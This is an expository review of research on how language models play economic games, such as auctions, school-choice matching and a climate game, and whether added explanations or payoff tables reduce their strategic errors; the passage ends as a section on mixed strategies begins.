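Their opponents mostly repeated a single action for 100 rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, Mixtral 8x7B predicted the next move correctly 97 per cent of the time but scored 0.54 points per round less than a perfect player. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost only 0.05. Including its own prediction in the prompt did not close the gap, so the researchers gave Llama 3 70B the true next move. The table shows how many points Llama lost per round compared with perfect play. The last row shows the result for a simple learning program that had to discover the payoffs by trial and error.

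| | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| True next move given | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| True next move given, with emphasis on maximising points | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Learning program | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Once the model knows the opponent's move, it only has to pick the action with the higher payoff, without averaging over possible moves. Even so, telling Llama the move barely reduced its loss in the battle of the sexes. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to difficulty reasoning over long prompts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss fell from 0.77 to 0.24 when the prompt left out the payoff rules but still gave the opponent's next move and emphasised points. The shorter prompt may have been easier to use, or the rules may have drawn attention to what the other player would earn.

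A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by DeepSeek lost 0.07 to 0.13 points per round against opponents that repeated one action, about as little as the learning program did. It lost far more in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma when the opponent reacted to its moves.

A fuller test would add one piece of help at a time. In the example at the start of this section, the first prompt would give only the game and its history, and the second would add that the other player chooses J 30 per cent of the time. The third would add that J earns 3 points on average and F earns 4.9, and the fourth that F is the best response. If the model switches from J to F after the second prompt, its forecast was probably wrong. If it switches after the third, it probably miscalculated. If it switches only after the fourth, it may simply be following advice. If it still chooses J, it may prefer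 J for some reason, or its choice may be an execution failure.

### Execution failure or concern for the other player

The choice of game can help separate execution failures from preferences. When a partner always chooses J in the battle of the sexes, choosing F leaves both players with nothing. Neither a kind player nor one with an ordinary dislike of inequality would want that, so Llama's losses there look like execution failures. In Riemer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an altruist could deliberately cooperate with a cooperator, earning 8 points instead of 10 to raise the partner's payoff from 0 to 8. Riemer and colleagues used all three games partly to check whether altruism could explain the poor results.

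Sobotka and colleagues addressed the problem in their prompt, which states that all players, "including you, want to maximize their payoff (number of points)". If a model accepts this aim, sacrificing points for the opponent would be an error relative to it. But the sentence only describes what the players want, and a model trained to be considerate may still act that way after reading it.

The random payoffs provide better evidence against altruism. A model that gave as much weight to the opponent's points as to its own, and made no errors, would still choose the selfish best response in about three quarters of the games, because the two players' payoffs were unrelated. It would achieve roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, about twice what Llama achieved. For altruism alone to explain Llama's result, Llama would have to give the opponent's points more than twice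 as much weight as its own.

Sobotka and colleagues also considered whether training models to follow instructions had made them less focused on points. They found similar results in versions of Qwen3 without that training. But these tests measured how well the models had inferred facts about the game and the opponent, not how they chose, so the tests can't show whether the training made the models more generous.

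The same prompt also includes a warning that players "may adapt their strategies as they play more rounds", although the opponent's probabilities never changed. A model that believed this could reasonably give less weight to the history, or choose an action in the hope of influencing the opponent. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be sensible choices based on a different forecast of the opponent's play.

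Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure execution failure without assuming that the model wants points. They define the gap as

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the chosen action

where the probabilities come from a probe and the values come from the model's own past choices. If a model in the battle of the sexes valued only its own points, choosing J with a 30 per cent forecast would give a gap of 4.9 − 3 = 1.9.

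They applied this to gpt-oss 20B as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door, with no opponent. Reasoning before each move reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the probe became less certain about where the model was. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. However, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves in new positions before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four directions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a wrong estimate of the model's preferences.

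## Spelling out the consequences of bids and school rankings

A model that plays badly against an opponent may have guessed wrong about what the opponent would do. Games with a dominant strategy remove that explanation, because the best choice is the same whatever the others do. Two examples are the second-price auction and deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning school places. In both, the best strategy is to be truthful, but the reason isn't obvious from the rules. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) spelled out the consequences of each choice to language models and checked whether the models chose better.

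### Why a truthful bid is best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins the item but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 30 dollars to one bidder. Winning it at a price p then earns that bidder 30 − p dollars, and losing earns nothing. The table shows what three bids would earn.

| Highest bid from anyone else | Bidding 25 earns | Bidding 30 earns | Bidding 35 earns |
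|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 28 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Bidding below 30 never lowers the price of winning, since the other bids set it. The bidder only loses some auctions they could have won at a profit, as in the second row. Bidding above 30 only adds wins at a loss, as in the third. Bidding 30 is therefore at least as good as any other bid in every row, so bidders don't need to reason about their competitors, as *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) points out.

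In the more familiar first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. A truthful bid earns nothing even if it wins, so bidders have to bid below their value to profit. For n bidders with values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the Nash equilibrium as bidding (n − 1)/n of one's value. With three bidders, someone who values the item at 30 dollars would bid 20 dollars.

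Small mistakes in a second-price auction cost very little. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders, whose values were between 0 and 49 dollars. If the other two bid truthfully, a bidder with a value of 30 expects to earn about 3.80 dollars by bidding 30. Bidding 27 lowers that by about 10 cents on average, and bidding 33 lowers it by about 12. A player who made random errors but avoided the costly ones would therefore bid too high about as often as too low.

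### What the models bid

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models understood the task but still made mistakes. The prompt gave the rules, explained how winning would change the model's earnings, and stated the model's own value. The model wrote a short plan and then a bid.

All four models bid too low on average, by $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma. People usually bid too high. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a laboratory experiment by Kagel and Levin for comparison. In that experiment, 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value and only 6 per cent were below it.

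Zhu and colleagues then added different texts to the rules. The table lists eight of the twenty they tried, with the average distance in dollars between bid and value. The figures without help differ slightly because some texts had their own comparison runs.

| What the added text did | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Laid out the two outcomes: win and pay the second-highest bid, or lose and pay nothing | 3.20 | 1.29 |
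| Stated why truthful bidding is safe: the bid decides whether you win, and the others' bids decide what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Restated the rule, with the highest rival bid as the "price to win" | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Asked for the worst case of each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Asked for the others' possible bids and the best response to each | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| Asked what the others would do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
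| Asked what the others expected the model to do | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| Said that all bidders are rational and know it, and asked what strategy they would all settle on | 3.16 | 2.13 |

Laying out the outcomes reduced the error by more than half, and all four models improved. The text described winning and losing as two paths and explained that the bid determines the path but not the payment. Asking the models to work through the cases themselves made no difference. This suggests that they had trouble with the comparison itself, and that thinking about the right things would not have been enough to solve the problem.

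The worst-case prompt is a clearer example of a request that changed what the models wrote without improving their bids. The share of plans that discussed a worst case rose from 2 to 43 per cent, but the average error hardly changed. Claude and Gemma improved somewhat, while Gemini and GPT-4o got worse. Plans that discussed the worst case led to bids no more accurate than plans that didn't.

When the prompt asked what the other bidders would do, all four models bid further from their true value. A forecast was of no use to them in this auction, and asking for one seems to have encouraged them to try to undercut the other bidders. Asking what the others expected had a similar effect on average, but Gemini improved and the overall change was not statistically significant.

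The improvements are also less certain than they look from the averages. Considered alone, the gains from laying out the outcomes and from stating the safety of truthful bidding had p-values of 0.017 and 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a researcher who tries twenty texts will probably find one that seems to work by chance. After correction for all twenty, both gains had a q-value (a p-value adjusted for the number of comparisons) of 0.068, just above the threshold. Zhu and colleagues had included these two texts in their four main comparisons, so the uncorrected figures are still some evidence. Neither gain was significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation. But that test can detect very little with only four models, since all four would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

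### School rankings

In deferred acceptance, each student submits a ranking of schools, and each school has a priority order over students. All students first apply to their top choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace a held student with lower priority. The procedure ends when there are no more rejections.

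Because every acceptance is provisional until the end, a student loses nothing by trying for a popular school first. Suppose a student prefers school X to school Y but has little chance at X. If X rejects her, she applies to Y and competes on the same terms as if she had listed Y first. If she had listed Y first, she might have missed a place at X. Many studies of real admissions therefore treat submitted rankings as the students' true preferences, although *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes newer methods that allow for untruthful ones.

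Zhu and colleagues ran this procedure with four students and four schools with one place each. The prompt listed the student's preferences in order, so a model could report them truthfully by copying them. It also gave the student's priority at each school and a fixed ranking that "most applicants" seemed to favour, which could lead a model to rank the schools tactically. The researchers measured error as the share of the six pairs of schools that a model put in the wrong order.

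Without help, the average error was 4.2 per cent. Swapping two neighbouring schools puts one pair in six out of order, so this equals one such swap in every four rankings. A text that described the procedure as a tree of acceptances and rejections reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, and all four models improved. Another text explained that a rejection only sends the student on to the next choice and that the ranking sets the order in which choices are considered. With it, the error fell to 0.2 per cent, or roughly one swap in 80 rankings.

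As in the auctions, asking the models to reason more for themselves could increase their errors. When the prompt asked where the student would apply after a first rejection, and whether that should affect the ranking, the average error rose to 7.8 per cent. Gemma's error rose from 2.6 to 12.7 per cent, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. Asking what other students would do raised the average to 5.1 per cent, and asking what they expected raised it to 9.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such questions give a model more to base tactics on without making it clear that tactics are useless here.

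A truthful ranking doesn't show that a model understands the procedure either. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that models ranked truthfully far more often than people under deferred acceptance. But their truthfulness did not consistently follow the incentives. Under top trading cycles, another procedure in which truth is a dominant strategy, models were not always more truthful than under a modified form of deferred acceptance in which lying can get a better result. Models may often rank truthfully because they report the preferences they were given, without working out whether doing so is best.

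### What the models planned to do

The written plans help identify the kind of error the models made in the auctions. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for the four models. Most of the mistakes were therefore already in the plan, and few came from failing to carry it out.

The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin. With a value of 34 dollars, for example, GPT-4o planned to "bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid 33.90. A lower bid increases the winner's profit in a first-price auction but not in a second-price auction, so the model was wrong about the effect of its bid. The bid would be poor even in a first-price auction, because it would leave a profit of 10 cents, whereas the equilibrium bid with three bidders would be about 22.67. GPT-4o seems to have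 applied a rule of thumb without calculating the best bid for either auction.

Zhu and colleagues checked this by changing the payment rule. An intention to bid below value appeared in 66 per cent of GPT-4o's plans when the winner paid the highest bid, 68 per cent when the winner paid the second-highest and 60 per cent when the winner paid the third-highest. GPT-4o's average bids under these rules were 82, 88 and 88 per cent of its value. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids would be two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value. A player who worked out the consequences of each rule should have responded much more strongly, whatever its goal.

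However, first-price reasoning does not account for the largest errors. Bids were 1.84 dollars too low on average when the plan was to bid somewhat below value, and 4.84 dollars too low when the plan didn't relate the bid to the value in this way. In one plan of the second kind, Gemini had a value of 17 and decided that half of it was a good starting point. Gemma wrote more than half of these plans, and described its approach as cautious or conservative in about three quarters of those it wrote. Claude sometimes misread the rules, calling the auction "first-price" in 19 per cent of the plans it wrote without help.

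The plans reveal much less about why the help worked. None of the 600 plans written after the safety statement repeated its point that the bid decides whether the model wins, not what it pays. The share that correctly stated the payment rule didn't rise either, although the bids improved. The plans were only about 70 words long, so a model may have used the information without mentioning it. Or the statement may have led it to bid better without improving its understanding, and the plans don't show which happened.

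### An auction that takes over the comparison

An ascending-clock auction gives bidders the same incentives as a second-price auction but splits the bid into a series of simpler decisions. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each step, every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. A bidder's best strategy is to stay until the price reaches what the item is worth to them.

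The reason is easier to see here than with a sealed bid, because the bidder doesn't have to consider every possible set of rival bids separately. If the item is worth 30 dollars to a bidder and the price is 22, a bidder who leaves earns nothing. Staying can't do worse, because the bidder can still leave before the price passes 30. Economists call this kind of auction obviously strategy-proof, meaning that whenever a bidder could deviate from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

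The average underbid fell for every model in Zhu and colleagues' version, where the price rose by 50 cents at a time and bidders did not see when others left.

| Model | Average underbid, sealed bid | Average underbid, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.30 | 0.30 |

Gemma's improvement is hard to reconcile with a stable preference for bidding low, since it could have left the clock auction early and mostly didn't. The comparison is limited because the auction ends before the winner leaves, so we don't know the highest price the winner would have accepted.

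When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as the price at which the bidder would leave a clock auction, the share of GPT-4o's bids within 2 per cent of its value rose from 28 to 45 per cent, but Gemini's share fell from 62 to 37 per cent. This description seems to have helped less consistently than having the models decide at each price.

### Whether a low bid could be a preference

A dislike of risk is the most natural candidate. In an earlier paper, *Learning from synthetic labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described their models' bids as consistent with those of risk-averse people. Attitudes to risk affect the best bid in a first-price auction, but not in a second-price auction where bidders know what the item is worth to them. In that second-price auction, a truthful bid never loses money, and no other bid earns more against any set of rival bids, so even a very cautious bidder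 has no reason to bid less.

Models nevertheless associate low bids with caution. When Zhu and colleagues told four models to behave like someone who would pay only 4 dollars for an even chance of winning 10 dollars or nothing, the average error rose from 3.20 to 4.71 dollars, and all four bid further from their value. A model that bids low to be safe may really prefer safety, but it is wrong about what makes a bid safe. Its low bid then comes from both the preference and the mistake, so explaining the outcomes should correct the bid without changing the preference.

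Concern for the other bidders is harder to rule out by logic alone. Suppose a model values the item at 30 dollars and its rivals bid 40 and 20. If the model bids 30, the winner pays 30. If it bids 25, the winner pays only 25, at no cost to the model. A bidder who cared a little about its rivals and not at all about the seller could therefore have a good reason to bid low.

The evidence gives little support to this explanation. The typical plan is about the model's own profit. GPT-4o also bid below its value about as often in first-price auctions, where this kind of generosity is impossible because a losing bid doesn't change what the winner pays. The two helpful texts gave a generous bidder no reason to stop, yet the bids rose. Shah and colleagues told their models that the "top priority" was to maximise expected profit. GPT-4o and Gemini still mostly underbid, though Claude more often bid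 too high. Given that aim, bidding too low and bidding too high are both mistakes.

In school choice, an untruthful ranking is more likely to reflect a preference. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) proves that a student who feels losses more strongly than gains can do best with an untruthful ranking, depending on the chances of admission. Such a student might rank a favourite school lower to avoid hoping for a place and being disappointed. Learning that a rejection leads to another application would not make the rejection less disappointing, so it would give this student little reason to change the ranking. Since the untruthful rankings almost disappeared when the prompt explained this rule, most of them probably came from misunderstanding the procedure.

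### Information or advice

None of the helpful texts included an instruction to be truthful, and the auction texts didn't name an amount or include the words "bid your value". But in the safety statement, the model was also asked to think of its bid as a "maximum price". The most a bidder should be willing to pay is the item's value, so this comes close to stating the best response. The text with the two paths contained more of the comparison, but it also ended with a hint, labelled a "key insight", about what the bid does and doesn't affect, so its effect can't be attributed to the outcomes alone.

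Another prompt told the models that all bidders were rational and asked what strategy they would all settle on. It reduced the average error by 1.03 dollars, nearly as much as the 1.25 dollars from the safety statement, although it added nothing about payoffs. It may have led the models to recall the textbook answer for a second-price auction, and the safety statement may have done the same. However, a hint that there is a standard answer was evidently not always enough. The prompt that asked for a best response to each possible bid also asked whether one strategy worked well regardless of what the others did, and it had no such effect.

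A plain table of earnings, like the one at the start of this section, would be a better test because it contains no advice. An experimenter could give a model one table for a second-price auction and another for a first-price auction. A model that used the tables would bid its value in the second-price auction and well below it in the first-price auction, while a model that took the tables as a sign to be honest would bid its value in both. Zhu and colleagues also tested a false safety statement, which could show whether models follow such statements without checking them, but they have not released the results.

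### More capable models

Newer models made almost no errors for the helpful texts to correct. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3 cents without help, and it stayed at that level when Zhu and colleagues laid out the outcomes or stated that truthful bidding was safe. Many of the models' plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

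Some less advanced models also bid truthfully without an explanation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two Llama models, in which the winning bidder valued the item at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Since the next-highest value was 65, those bids still won and probably left the model as well off, or nearly so, as a bid of 90 would have, so it had little reason to be more precise.

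An accurate explanation could also introduce a mistake in the newer models. The text that called the highest rival bid the "price to win" describes the same auction as the original rules. Yet with this text, Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly truthful bids to an average error of 8.70 dollars, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from 0.12 to 2.24 dollars. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them written after this text, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium for a different auction, the first-price auction, where each of three bidders should bid two thirds of their value. An experimenter who knew only that its bids changed after it received true information might have concluded that the earlier, truthful bids were the error.

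## Showing full payoff tables in a four-player climate game

A payoff table helps a player less than an explanation does, because the player still has to compare the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Personas Override Payoffs*, tested such tables in a game about climate policy. They also varied whether each player had a persona (a description of the role to play). In each game, one language model decided separately for each of the four roles.

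| Player | Green action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialist | Produce cleanly | Pollute |
| Government | Regulate | Leave the rules as they are |
| Activist | Campaign | Stay quiet |
| Citizen | Buy green products | Buy cheap ones |

Each of the four players chooses between two actions, which gives 16 combinations. In the green outcome all four take the green action, and in the polluting outcome none does.

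Manoranjan and Gaikwad created payoffs for 53 scenarios, and GPT-5 mini wrote a short story to match each one. In the 41 green scenarios, the green outcome is a Nash equilibrium and the polluting outcome is not. In one of these, a carbon tax makes clean production four times as profitable as polluting. In the other 12 scenarios, the polluting outcome is an equilibrium and the green one is not. In one of those, a trade embargo cuts off the parts clean factories need.

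Four open models from 2024 or earlier played every scenario five times in each of four conditions: with or without personas, and with the payoffs shown or hidden. When the payoffs were hidden, the models saw only the story. A game counted as a success if the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium. This is a strict standard, because a game fails if even one player could gain by switching. If each player independently took the equilibrium action 90 per cent of the time, the group would reach that equilibrium in 66 per cent of games.

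The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium.

| Model | Scenarios | Persona, hidden | Persona, shown | No persona, hidden | No persona, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Polluting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Polluting | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Polluting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Polluting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Green | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
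| Qwen2.5 7B | Green | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Green | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Green | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

### What else changed in the prompts

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override payoffs. However, their prompts changed more than the persona and the table. Players without a persona instead received an instruction to choose "a best response to others' expected actions (Nash equilibrium)". The prompts that showed payoffs also included an instruction to identify a Nash equilibrium. The last column therefore reports results from prompts with the payoff table, two instructions to look for an equilibrium, and no persona.

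Comparing the columns partly separates these effects. With the payoffs hidden, replacing the persona with the best-response instruction made no difference in the polluting scenarios and changed the green results by less than 7 percentage points. With the personas kept, adding the table changed the green results by between −14.7 and +2.0 points. The large shifts appeared only when the persona was removed and the table was shown.

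This still leaves open whether removing the role description or adding the best-response instruction made the table effective. Testing two more prompts would help settle this, one with both the role description and the instruction and one with neither.

The personas also gave the players their own aims. The activist's persona describes someone who organises "pressure for ambitious climate action" and includes a warning that silence risks losing momentum. Activists who campaign even when this loses them points may be playing the assigned role, and one such player is enough to prevent the polluting equilibrium. The zeros in the persona columns are therefore weak evidence that the model itself preferred a green outcome. They could occur even if the other three players read the table correctly and acted on it.

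### Changed choices in the polluting scenarios

Without personas, the two Qwen models went from almost never reaching an equilibrium to usually reaching one when they were given the payoff table. The instruction had set their aim, so their earlier choices were mistakes relative to that aim, but not necessarily miscalculations. Unlike the rules of a public goods game, the embargo story doesn't include enough information for a model to work out the payoffs, such as how many points the activist gets for staying quiet. The table therefore supplied missing facts as well as saving a calculation, and the earlier choices may have been reasonable guesses. A test for miscalculation alone would need a version without the table whose rules still let a player work out the payoffs.

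Showing the payoff table changed Llama's and Mistral's choices even when the players had personas, although neither model ever reached an equilibrium in these scenarios. With personas and hidden payoffs, all four players acted green in 27 of 60 games for Llama and 35 for Mistral. With personas and the table, this happened in no games for either model.

Without personas, the all-green games also fell, from 16 to 0 for Llama and from 13 to 0 for Mistral. Some players must still have chosen actions that were not best responses, although the prompt asked for best responses and included the payoffs. They may have misread the table, failed to act on it, or been influenced by action names such as POLLUTE and CLEAN. A breakdown of the choices by role would narrow down the cause, because a model that always campaigned as the activist would have a different problem from one that erred in every role.

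Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that more than 99 per cent of the equilibria reached with personas were green, and infer that personas steer models towards socially preferred outcomes. But they label an equilibrium as green or polluting by the type of scenario, so the figure mostly reflects the fact that models with personas reached an equilibrium in green scenarios and not in polluting ones. Their separate count of outcomes includes no polluting ones, even for the 54 games in which Qwen2.5 32B reached an equilibrium in polluting scenarios, so it is uncertain whether all four players took the polluting side in those games.

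### Why attainment fell in the green scenarios

In the green scenarios without personas, all four models reached an equilibrium less often when they had the table. Llama's rate fell by 4.4 points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 79.5. A table that only corrected errors should not have lowered these rates, because the prompt still asked for a Nash equilibrium and the green outcome was still one.

This is strong evidence against treating every shift away from cooperation as a corrected mistake. Qwen's players became less green when they had the payoffs, even though each player in these scenarios did best by acting green as long as the others did. Their earlier choices were therefore consistent with self-interest, while the later ones often weren't. An experimenter who saw only the shift could naturally conclude that the earlier green choices had been errors.

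One possible explanation is that the model picks the selfish-looking action whenever it sees a payoff table and the words "Nash equilibrium", without comparing any numbers. Both are common in textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, where the equilibrium is the selfish action. A model using this shortcut would do well in polluting scenarios and badly in green ones.

The results don't fit the purest version of this shortcut, in which each player takes the polluting side with the same probability in every scenario. For Qwen2.5 32B to reach the polluting outcome 90 per cent of the time, that probability would have to be about 97.4 per cent, and all four players would then act green in fewer than one game in a million. The model reached an equilibrium in 34 of 205 green games, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 108. Both models must have responded to something in the scenarios, though a weaker version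 of the shortcut could still explain part of the fall.

The models may also have misread the table, in which case adding it caused errors that the story alone had not. Or some players may have read it correctly but doubted that the others would act green. Acting green is a best response when the other three act green, but it may not be if one of them holds out. A player who noticed this and expected a holdout could reasonably choose the other action. The group would then miss the equilibrium even though no one had miscalculated.

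### The work of reading 64 numbers

A full table for this game lists each player's payoff for each of the 16 combinations of actions, or 64 numbers. To find every equilibrium, a reader has to compare each player's two actions under eight combinations of the others' choices, for a total of 32 comparisons. A two-player game with two actions each needs only four. Manoranjan and Gaikwad say in one place that the table contains all four players' payoffs and in another that it contains only the player's own 16. With only its own payoffs, a model can find its best responses but generally can't identify an equilibrium, because that also depends on the others' payoffs.

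Models that followed the required format also had to choose an action before writing their explanation, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one explanation from a green scenario, Llama compared the highest payoff from clean production with the highest from polluting (12.0 against 1.0), and then the averages (10.1 against −1.8). This led to the right action in this case. But an average over all the rows treats every combination of the others' choices as equally likely, so it can mislead a player who has good reason to expect a particular combination.

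The layout can make the comparison unnecessarily hard. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's example table, for the industrialist in a debt crisis, lists eight rows for polluting and then eight for clean production, each group sorted from highest payoff to lowest. The payoff for polluting when nobody else acts green is in the first row, and the payoff for clean production in the same situation is in the last. Below are four of the eight comparisons with the two payoffs side by side.

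| Government | Activist | Citizen | Payoff from polluting | Payoff from clean production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves rules alone | Quiet | Buys cheap | 15.0 | −0.5 |
| Leaves rules alone | Campaigns | Buys green | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Regulates | Quiet | Buys cheap | 12.0 | 0.5 |
| Regulates | Campaigns | Buys green | 9.5 | 3.0 |

Polluting earns the industrialist at least 6.5 points more in all eight comparisons, so it is a dominant strategy. The new layout adds no information, so a preference over outcomes can't explain a choice that changes with the layout. The model either had trouble reading the original table or responded to the layout itself.

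The table can be much shorter if the prompt also fixes the other players' choices. Suppose the government keeps the rules unchanged, the activist stays quiet and the citizen buys cheap goods. The industrialist's payoffs below come from the same example, and the other players' payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Industrialist's action | Industrialist | Government | Activist | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
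| Pollute | 15.0 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Produce cleanly | −0.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

This table has eight numbers instead of 64 and still shows everyone's payoffs. Producing cleanly lowers the industrialist's payoff by 15.5 points and raises the others' payoffs by 8 in total, so a player would have to value the others' points almost twice as much as its own to choose it for their benefit. If a model chose clean production and could also state these figures correctly, miscalculation would be unlikely to explain the choice. The short table covers only one combination of the others' choices, so it tests only the best response to that combination. An experimenter could repeat it for several combinations.

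### Payoff formats in other games

A routing game provides better evidence that doing a calculation for a model can change its choice. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. In one version, drivers could use a bridge between the two main routes. Taking the bridge is a dominant strategy, because a driver who takes it always loses at least 30 fewer points than on the alternatives. But each driver loses 360 points if all 18 take the bridge and 300 if they avoid it and split evenly between the main routes, so avoiding it can look like cooperation.

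The experimenters varied how the prompt presented earlier rounds. Some drivers saw the payoff they had earned, and others saw their regret, which is how much more they would have earned on the best route, given what everyone else did. The table shows the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the bridge.

| History in the prompt | With payoffs | With regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 9.9 |
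| Full conversation, own choices only | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| Summary, everyone's choices | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Summary, own choices only | 15.9 | 17.7 |

The rows with everyone's choices are the most useful for this test because a model could have calculated its regret from the rules and the history, so stating the regret mainly saved it a calculation. Stating it roughly doubled bridge use in the full conversation and raised it by 60 per cent in the summary. Much of the apparent cooperation was therefore probably a failure to work out the payoffs from the other routes. The driver may also have taken the word "regret" as a hint to reduce it. In the version without a bridge, where neither route is better once drivers split evenly, stating the regret had no consistent effect.

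Shorter histories also brought play closer to the equilibrium, and so did leaving out the other drivers' choices. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that long conversations made the models shortsighted. This is a reason to doubt that showing 64 payoffs always helps more than showing eight.

A prompt's layout can change a model's choices even when the layout has nothing to do with the payoffs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which a persona told each player to be strategic and maximise its payoff. Pairs of GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when this persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was written as a paragraph. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.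 Changing how the prompt displayed the history usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points.

On Qwen2.5 32B, the persona's layout has nearly as large an effect as the payoff table. An experiment with payoff tables therefore needs several models and placebo help in a similar layout. Such checks are not routine. For example, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always listed its four payoffs in the same order and notes that the effect of this choice is unresolved.

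Models can also misread a small table. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which players should keep their penalties low. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently tried to maximise them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that played textbook games perfectly could do much worse on newly generated payoffs. A correct choice from a familiar table is therefore poor evidence that the model read it.

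Models can also behave differently from one another even when the payoff table is short. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same four payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours, and the models' cooperation rates differed widely.

Reading payoffs is probably less of a problem for the newest models. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99 per cent of the time in games with a known equilibrium, while most other leading models did so 87 to 95 per cent of the time in the hardest of these games. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models that reasoned before answering gave much the same answers across 12 versions of a prompt when the payoffs favoured one action.

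Recent models can still miss an equilibrium in which they would earn more. In the common-fund game of *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, nobody paying is the only equilibrium when the chance of disaster is below one half. If that chance is 30 per cent, each player keeps 28 points on average when nobody pays, and 20 when the players split the cost of preventing the disaster equally. At risks below one half, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B players had lower expected earnings than in the no-payment equilibrium in every game, and groups of GPT-5.6 Luna players did in 80 per cent of games. Showing the models both figures side by side would test whether they paid by mistake. If they still paid, concern for the other players would be a poor explanation, because paying lowered the whole group's earnings.

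## Giving models code and random number tools in games of mixed strategies

A payoff table shows which action does best against each choice the others might make. But in some games, any action does badly if the opponent can predict it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always chooses heads will lose every round to an opponent who notices. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

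To play a mixed strategy, a player has to choose probabilities and then make choices that follow them. Language models can fail at either step, and a random number tool helps only with the second.

### The equilibrium when one prize is larger

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster tested the two steps separately, using a form of matching pennies that the economists Goeree and Holt had given to people. These are the payoffs in dollars, with Row's first.

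| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
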